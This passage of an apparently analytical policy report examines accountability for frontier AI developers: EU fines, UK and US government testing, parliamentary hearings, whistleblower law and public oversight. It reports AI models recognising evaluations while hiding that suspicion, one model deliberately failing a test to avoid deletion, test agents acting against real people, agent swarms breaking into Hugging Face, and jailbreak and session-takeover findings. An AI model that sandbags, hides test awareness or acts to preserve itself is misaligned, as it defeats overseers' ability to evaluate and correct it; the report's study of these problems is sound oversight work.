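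A team of thirty-six is large compared with New York's oversight office but small for the job, since the companies it supervises employ thousands of people and release new models every few weeks. The Commission can hire independent experts for particular evaluations, but it will choose from the same small pool as developers looking for auditors in Illinois.

Besides limits on money and staff, the AI Office faces worries about European competitiveness, which had slowed the Act's implementation, according to Uuk's summary of the Times's findings. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more firmly if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

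### What a fine would cost

The AI Act's fines are much larger than any of the American penalties. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's turnover in the preceding financial year was $13 billion, roughly what the press reported for 2025, and that each authority imposes its maximum. It also assumes that California finds one violation of SB 53 and that a court treats each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation of the Unfair Competition Law by one defendant.

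| Law | Calculation | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI would need to take in this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of $13 billion | $390 million | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | One violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | 80 × $2,500 | $200,000 | 8 minutes |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Every additional $10 billion of turnover raises the European maximum by $300 million, so a fine based on 2026 turnover could be much higher. California's maximums depend on how a court counts violations. An order to change OpenAI's practices could also cost the company more than the penalties.

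A company deciding how careful to be will also consider how likely a fine is. If it expects a 10% chance of paying $390 million, the expected cost is $39 million, or about one day's revenue. Doubling the chance to 20% would raise that cost as much as doubling the maximum fine. A developer that expected to gain more than $39 million by skipping a safety review would have a financial reason to skip it.

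The European fine would still be the bigger threat. A guaranteed $1 million penalty would cost more on average only if the chance of paying the full $390 million fell below about 1 in 390.

Delay also weakens the deterrent. If the company discounts future money by about 10% a year, a two-year wait cuts the expected $39 million to $32 million. This reduction is modest, and a fast-growing company's turnover could rise enough by the time of the fine to more than cancel it. The main problem with delay is that the conduct continues, or its consequences arrive, before anyone rules on it. The managers who took the risk may also have left by then.

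### Two years to fine X

The Commission was slow to enforce a similar law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and also lets it demand information, investigate and impose fines. It opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023 and published preliminary findings the following July. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings, it fined the company €120 million for failings that included misleading "verified" badges and an inadequate public record of advertisements. Other parts of the case remained open.

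If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and took about two years to decide it, the decision would come around the end of 2028. Developers revise their frameworks so often that OpenAI might have long since replaced the framework and models at issue.

One case is limited evidence of how long an investigation of OpenAI would take. The fine on X was the first under the Digital Services Act, so officials were learning as they went, and the badges were not urgent. OpenAI has also admitted many of the basic facts about its break-in, which should shorten the investigation. But the Commission would have to settle whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, which is a harder legal question than any about badges. Binding commitments could bring results sooner than a fine, if OpenAI offered them.

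The Commission and its AI Office are the forum to which developers answer. Obligation, information and debate count as exercised, because OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer formal requests and the Commission has asked follow-up questions. The law also requires judgment and sanction, but the Commission has not used either. Unlike the American state laws, the AI Act lets the forum judge whether a developer's own rules are good enough, and the forum can punish both bad answers and bad conduct.

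## Government testing by consent in the United Kingdom and the United States

By early December 2026, the European Union's AI Office had the power to test frontier models but hadn't used it. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, yet it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on developers' permission.

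### How the institutes get access

The British institute grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Developers agreed there to submit new models for testing before release, but some of them didn't. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. According to Wired-Gov, the committee wanted the next government to name the companies responsible. Cooperation later improved, and in 2025 Britain signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI.

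CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. It announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders can't tell what it may publish without a company's consent.

Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and published an unflattering evaluation. Government testers can therefore be more candid about open-weight developers that don't cooperate than about developers whose permission they need, but only after a model's release.

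In Britain, the institute publishes some results in its own papers, and developers report others in the system cards they write. Many details stay private, often for good reason, because publishing instructions for getting around a model's safeguards would help attackers.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a separate American channel for cyber risks. Models that cross a classified threshold can undergo a voluntary review of up to 30 days before selected partners get access to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the work. Because the threshold is classified, a developer would struggle to contest the agency's decision, and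 the public couldn't follow the dispute.

### What the tests have found

The British institute tests models before and after deployment, and companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Its best-known recent result, published in May 2026, concerns how long a cyber task can be before frontier models stop finishing it reliably. The institute found that this limit had been doubling about every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase each year. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Developers can measure their own models, but measuring the whole field requires an outsider with access to several companies' models.

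The institute also tests safeguards by attacking them. It recorded how long its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

CAISI's most useful published success came in 2025, when it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and a formal legal demand is unlikely to have produced a faster fix.

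Testing also creates risks. In August the British institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, including the institute's. Although the institute published its own failure, it will find it harder to criticise OpenAI for insecure test environments.

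### The White House asks companies to hold back

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. It wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

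The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, as reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute later tested at least one more Claude model before its release.

The interruption was short, but it showed that Britain had no legal right to access. A request from the US government was enough to suspend Britain's access, without anyone breaking a contract or repealing a law. The American concern about security had some basis, since the British institute had itself just lost control of some agents.

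### What the Commons committee found

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

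The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Four of them bear directly on testing:

| Gap | What the institute can do now | Nearest power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory access to models | Ask the developer | The EU's AI Office can demand access but has not yet done so |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Test the models it receives | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, mainly against the company's own rules |
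| No proof of safety before release | Read what the developer volunteers | The EU's Code of Practice asks for a report on each model by its release |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Advise the developer and ministers | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model but has not yet done so |

The verification gap would remain even if every developer handed over every model, because a model test leaves out the rest of the company.

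The power to stop a release depends on a definition of acceptable risk, which the committee also lists as missing. Suppose the institute found that a model could help a competent amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer replied that its filters were good enough. A minister with the power to halt the release would still have to decide how effective the filters needed to be. The committee insists that the government, which answers to Parliament, should make such decisions instead of companies.

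American experience suggests that a government also needs a milder option than a shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. CAISI has no such authority of its own. An official who can only send a nonbinding request or order a worldwide shutdown will probably send the request nearly every time.

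To close the gaps, the committee recommends targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It thinks none of these would be enough alone, and asks the government for a strategy that explains how old and new laws would fit together.

Governments normally reply to Commons committees within two months, so this reply would be due in mid-January 2027. Earlier signs of the government's position were vague. In April Narayan told a member of Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should face regulation at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That principle suits the summer's incidents poorly, because they all happened during development or testing. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee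 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Tests that models recognise

Even with guaranteed access, testers might not be able to judge a model reliably, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

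This matters most when testers want to know how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, which is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way in a real company.

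A rough calculation shows how much a clean test can lose its value as evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that such a model always reveals the tendency unless it suspects a test, in which case it always behaves safely. If the model never suspected a test, one clean result would reduce the 10% to zero. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, one clean result would reduce the 10% only to about 9.6%.

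Running 100 tests would bring the figure down to 0.2% if the model's lapses in suspicion were random, but they probably aren't. They may occur only in the dullest scenarios, where the model has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

The calculation is a worst case, since a model that considers the possibility of a test may well behave exactly as it otherwise would. Bad results are also still useful, because a model that sabotages research has done so even if it suspected a test. But the institute loses much of its ability to clear a model, and developers usually cite clean results when they want to release one.

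Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem but not immune. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

It is mildly encouraging that the testers behind the 96% figure could detect the suspicion. IAPS cites earlier results from the institute, published in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Suspicion is worse for testers when a model doesn't disclose it, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding it.

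Testers may be able to look inside a model to tell when it is treating a prompt as a test without saying so. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with public weights. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones. They also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests already look artificial to the model. A British access law should therefore cover a model's internals, because ordinary customer access wouldn't allow this kind of check.

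The institute's wider findings support the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) concludes that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. Britain's current arrangements do not let the institute forbid this.

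### Questions in Parliament and Congress

Only a person can explain why a company decided to release a model, because tests show only what the model does. On 13 October the Commons committee questioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in public. Three weeks earlier, it had invited them and published some of the questions it might ask, such as whether pre-release testing should be mandatory.

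The committee cleverly heard from former employees and outside researchers first, then put their evidence directly to the companies. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that one former OpenAI researcher told MPs an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This claim was second-hand, but MPs could ask Anthropic's representative about it at the hearing.

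The format was less impressive. The witness list shows that the companies sent policy executives, and the timetable allowed an hour for all four, or 15 minutes each including questions. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. Officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. So the hearing produced useful admissions about policy, though the clearest came from the government. The committee has left its inquiry open to return to unanswered questions.

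Commons committees can try to force companies to answer by ordering people to attend and produce documents, but this works best on people in Britain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation. The same committee did compel an American software executive who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. A Commons committee could not have summoned Anthropic's witness in October, Lord Booth-Smith, because he is a member of the House of Lords.

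The Business and Trade Committee (2026) has also had trouble getting answers from the institute. According to its letter to the institute's director, it asked for a meeting in July 2026 and heard nothing definite for almost two months. If the institute is to judge developers on the public's behalf, Parliament needs to be able to question it.

Congress has more forceful tools, since defying its subpoenas is a crime punishable by prison. The heads of Discord, Snap and X testified about child safety in January 2024 only after a Senate committee subpoenaed them. Hearings on frontier AI have been gentler. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Both statements are useful to have on the record, but they concern what the law should be,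 and senators learned much less about how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) considers Congress unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission, citing the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. That commission could issue subpoenas and had many months to study the replies. An AI commission with the same powers would probably learn more than a committee whose members each have five minutes to ask questions.

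### When having to answer improves decisions

Psychologists have tested whether people make better decisions when they expect to have to justify them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of these experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that the effect depends heavily on who asks for the justification and when. People who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, while those who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it.

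People are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their decision than about how it turned out.

In one of Tetlock's experiments, volunteers read the evidence in a murder case. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Volunteers who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only afterward did not.

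By this standard, the October hearing came too late to improve the decisions behind the summer's incidents, and the published questions gave the companies a fair idea of the committee's views. The hearing may improve later decisions if executives expect the committee to call them back. Testing before release is much better timed, and the testers are as well informed as any outsider. But they mostly examine the model, and the executives who decide whether to release it may never have to explain their reasoning to the testers.

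These were mostly laboratory experiments on individuals, many of them students. But a company's answer passes through lawyers and press officers, who may defend a decision they did not make. The findings are therefore more useful for deciding when officials should ask questions than for predicting how much the questions will help.

### Consent or compulsion

Britain's record is the best argument for consent. Its institute has tested dozens of models without a statute, while the AI Office, which has one, had tested none. The comparison is a little unfair because the institute started almost three years before the AI Office got its powers. Still, developers have good reasons to be open with a tester that can't fine them. They may share early versions of a model or weaken its safeguards for the test, and they get free expert help in return. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*,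 adds that the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, which matters because few frontier developers are based in Britain.

A law might damage this relationship, because companies that feared penalties might share only what the law required. Britain could reduce this risk by keeping the institute as a tester and giving enforcement to another body. In American aviation, similarly, one agency collects pilots' reports of their mistakes and another enforces the rules.

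Testing by consent is least reliable when a developer has the most to hide or when its own government tells it to refuse. A British law requiring access would help with a reluctant developer, which would have to accept testing or give up the British market. It would help less if the US government told a developer to refuse, because the developer might release its model later in Britain. The committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

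So the law should provide statutory access as a backstop, but it should also do more. The institute already sees many models, but developers don't have to reply when it disagrees with them. A duty to answer the institute's concerns in writing before release would be a small burden for a careful company, and Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that having to answer does the most good at that point.

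If the two testing institutes are treated as the forum, obligation, information and debate are at the developers' discretion, because a company can refuse to be tested or to answer questions. Judgment and sanction are absent, because the institutes report what models do but have no agreed standard for what is acceptable, and neither can delay a release. Parliament and Congress can compel answers, but frontier developers have so far mostly appeared by invitation. Counting the legislatures as forums would therefore raise debate to "required by law but unused".

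## Employees, users and the public as overseers

Governments, auditors and boards all question developers on behalf of other people. Opinions differ on whom they should represent, and the answer affects who may demand an account from developers rather than only complain.

### To whom developers should answer

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguish two general views of who should hold the powerful to account. One view gives this role to the people who granted them power, and the other to the people their decisions affect. In a democracy these are mostly the same people. An AI company gets its power from investors and customers, but a serious accident could hurt people who have never heard of the company.

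If developers answer to investors, the state has to protect everyone else through general laws. This works poorly for very large risks, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, so they may want to take a risk that nobody else would.

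Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders, not the wider public, can sue to enforce this duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Developers listen to customers, who can take their money elsewhere. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model when it launched GPT-5, then quickly restored it for paying users after many of them protested. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to their son's suicide. Customers are good at getting a company to restore a product they miss, but that same product may harm someone else.

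Most of the arrangements that work depend on governments, which can compel answers. But each government is accountable to its own voters. Australians can't vote in California, even though their government's health database was reportedly among the targets of OpenAI's agents. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* objects that governments regulate "when politically expedient", and proposes a layer of oversight independent of both companies and states.

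Everyone exposed to the risks of frontier AI has the strongest moral claim to an explanation from its developers but the least ability to get one, because eight billion people can't each question a company. They need a representative who knows what to ask. When a company won't provide the information this requires, employees are often the only people who can.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down because of the media coverage, and the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

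The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories arose from legal conduct.

### What the new laws protect

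Lawmakers have since tried to fill this gap. California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026, and Illinois's law will do so from January 2027. The European Union opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, and its general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. The federal bill is still a proposal.

| | SB 53 | Illinois | European Union | Federal bill |
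|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The same group | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The same danger, or a violation of the Illinois law | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", or weak security against theft |
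| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | Attorney general's hotline or an internal channel | Employer, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Remedy | Court order and legal fees | No private lawsuit under this law | Compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
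| Cash reward | None | None | None | None |

SB 53 protects only some whistleblowers, and only for some reports. Suppose one of the OpenAI staff on call on 27 June, when agents were moving around the company's network, had alerted the attorney general. A network engineer might not have counted as a covered employee. A safety researcher would have, but would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that OpenAI had violated SB 53. California later decided that even the break-in at Hugging Face was not reportable. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

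Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief directors every quarter, excluding anyone implicated. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* doesn't list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a penalty. An employee fired in retaliation would probably do better under the state's general whistleblower law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health and lets workers sue.

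The European tool accepts anonymous reports, so an engineer in San Francisco could use it. But if the company identified and fired the engineer, European employment law probably couldn't force it to rehire them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would offer Americans much stronger protection. It would cover employees who report a danger that breaks no law, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, even if nobody has been hurt. A whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance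 of a vote.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

None of the American laws or bills clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. This omission became important in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Talking to METR, he said, was his job. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, gives the other two accounts. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he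 spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, still available to her through an IT error, and reported it within minutes. (Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is firmly on the researchers' side.)

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published few specifics, and any developer must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But even if Korbak's account is accurate, the federal bill might not help him, because METR isn't a regulator, a member of Congress or his manager. The auditors hired under the White House accord will learn much less if employees think a candid answer could get them fired, so legislators should add auditors and evaluators to the list of people employees may safely speak to.

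Motive is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, once employees show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

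No one is known to have sued under SB 53's whistleblower rules. The closest case involves Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) dates the dismissal to September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual figures on employees' reports in January 2027, so outsiders may soon learn whether employees have made reports that did not become public.

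### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Corporate fraud offers much better evidence on whether insiders expose what companies hide. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales started with shareholder lawsuits against large American companies between 1996 and 2004. After removing cases that looked frivolous, they traced who had first revealed each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds.

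Employees accounted for 17% of detections, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator whose job this is, for only 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because they had spoken up.

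These figures cover only detected frauds. The same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so the employees who spoke up may be a small minority of those who knew.

### Whether cash rewards help

The 2010 study also compared industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have a good chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous suits.

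The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced SEC rewards for whistleblowers nationwide, but some companies were already exposed to similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared these companies with those that had not faced such laws before. They found that the new rewards made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies.

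The most common objection is that money attracts weak or self-interested reports. The SEC's own statistics partly support this. In the 2024 financial year, the agency received 24,980 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year, mostly for much older tips. But the SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case, so a useless report earns nothing. Useless reports mainly burden the staff who read them, and could overwhelm an office as small as New York's.

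Another objection is that money may put off people who would report misconduct for moral reasons. In a survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when the misconduct already offended people's ethics. The same may well apply to an AI researcher who fears a catastrophe.

Copying the SEC's whistleblower scheme for AI would also require larger fines. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected, and only if the penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so a whistleblower who exposed a single violation would get nothing. Under the same formula, a European fine of $390 million would lead to an award of $39 million to $117 million.

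Rewards based on fines also pay only for reports of lawbreaking, so they would not help someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. That person needs protection from dismissal and an official who can investigate. An existing scheme may already help with false statements, since an employee who can show that a developer misled investors about safety could report it to the SEC and claim a reward.

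### Complaints and lawsuits

People outside the companies can report incidents or complain to officials in California, Illinois and the European Union. But most incidents so far began inside companies, where the public could not see them. The developer also doesn't have to reply to people who complain, so they can only hope that an official will question the developer.

A lawsuit gives an injured person much more power. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI later stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents in the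 GPT-4o case sued.

Private lawsuits can obtain evidence and change products, but they often end without a judgment. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms, and no jury decided whether the companies had acted acceptably.

Lawsuits also generally need a victim whose injury lawyers can trace to a particular product. They therefore work far better for harm to one user than for a small risk of a disaster affecting millions, where nobody can show an injury until the disaster happens. Elon Musk made a different kind of claim against OpenAI, which he had helped found, arguing that it had strayed from its mission to benefit humanity. Claims Journal reports that a jury rejected the claim in May 2026.

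### Press exposure and open letters

Journalists can put a company's reputation at risk by questioning it publicly, and sometimes that is enough to change its behavior. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements within days of the Vox story. But reporters can't compel an answer, and they depend on insiders to tell them where to look.

Insiders who go public can at least get politicians' attention. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that American lawmakers were soon calling for new rules. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency". New York City's council, which was considering a package of AI bills, then invited Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives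 of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon gave both legislatures a reason to ask questions, but he had no power to make anyone answer them.

The largest employee protest, if it counts as one, was a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. On its first day, 1,134 people signed it, all of them working at companies that build frontier models (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that it did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

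The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This support made the letter more persuasive in Washington but useless for holding the companies to account, because the executives signed it rather than answering it.

In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The companies had no duty to reply. Employees' one serious sanction is to leave together, but when OpenAI's staff threatened this in 2023, they did so to get their chief executive reinstated after the board fired him.

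### Citizen panels

Some reformers want to give the public a more formal role. Just Security's proposal combines oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and "user councils". It is modeled on Meta's Oversight Board, where the proposal's author is a member. The board's 21 members can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts, but their broader recommendations aren't binding. Meta also chose many of the first members and is still the board's only source of money.

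The comparison with AI is limited because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but no board can undo the theft of a model's weights. The article acknowledges that an oversight body that only reacts to individual cases would be too slow for AI, and calls for one that can also issue guidance before harm occurs.

Anthropic tried something closer to a citizen panel in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. That model was less biased on nine social measures and about as good at language and mathematics. So ordinary people can write usable rules, but Anthropic decided what to do with them. It later announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude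 3's rules.

A panel can also judge the response to its work, as one did in France. In 2019 the French government convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected some, and his government weakened others. The citizens met again in 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. They had questioned the government and judged it by a clear standard, but they had no power to make it act.

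A panel of this kind could help decide how much risk is acceptable, which neither the state laws nor the British institute does. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, but they have no special authority to say whether one in a thousand is low enough. A legislature could ask a panel to recommend a limit, then write that limit into law and reconvene the panel a year later to question developers about how they had applied it.

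When the forum is the public, information counts as exercised, because insiders and reporters exposed OpenAI's exit agreements against the company's wishes. Obligation and debate are at the developer's discretion, since a company can ignore a letter or a journalist. Judgment and sanction are absent, because nobody has the authority to reach a finding on the public's behalf. An injured user who sues can get further, because a court can compel evidence and award damages.

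## Proposals to place permanent examiners inside AI companies

Courts, auditors and legislatures mostly question a developer after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei and others therefore want outsiders to work permanently inside AI companies, and some also want the government to be able to stop dangerous work.

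Bovens would class the power to block a training run as control in advance rather than accountability, because it doesn't require anyone to explain anything. A resident examiner can combine the two. If she asks engineers why they are continuing a risky test and then judges their answer, she is holding them to account as any forum would, but much sooner.

An examiner at OpenAI who saw the 27 June alert might have asked that day why the test was continuing, more than two weeks before Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. But asking would have achieved little unless the examiner could get someone to stop the test.

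### Four proposals from late 2026

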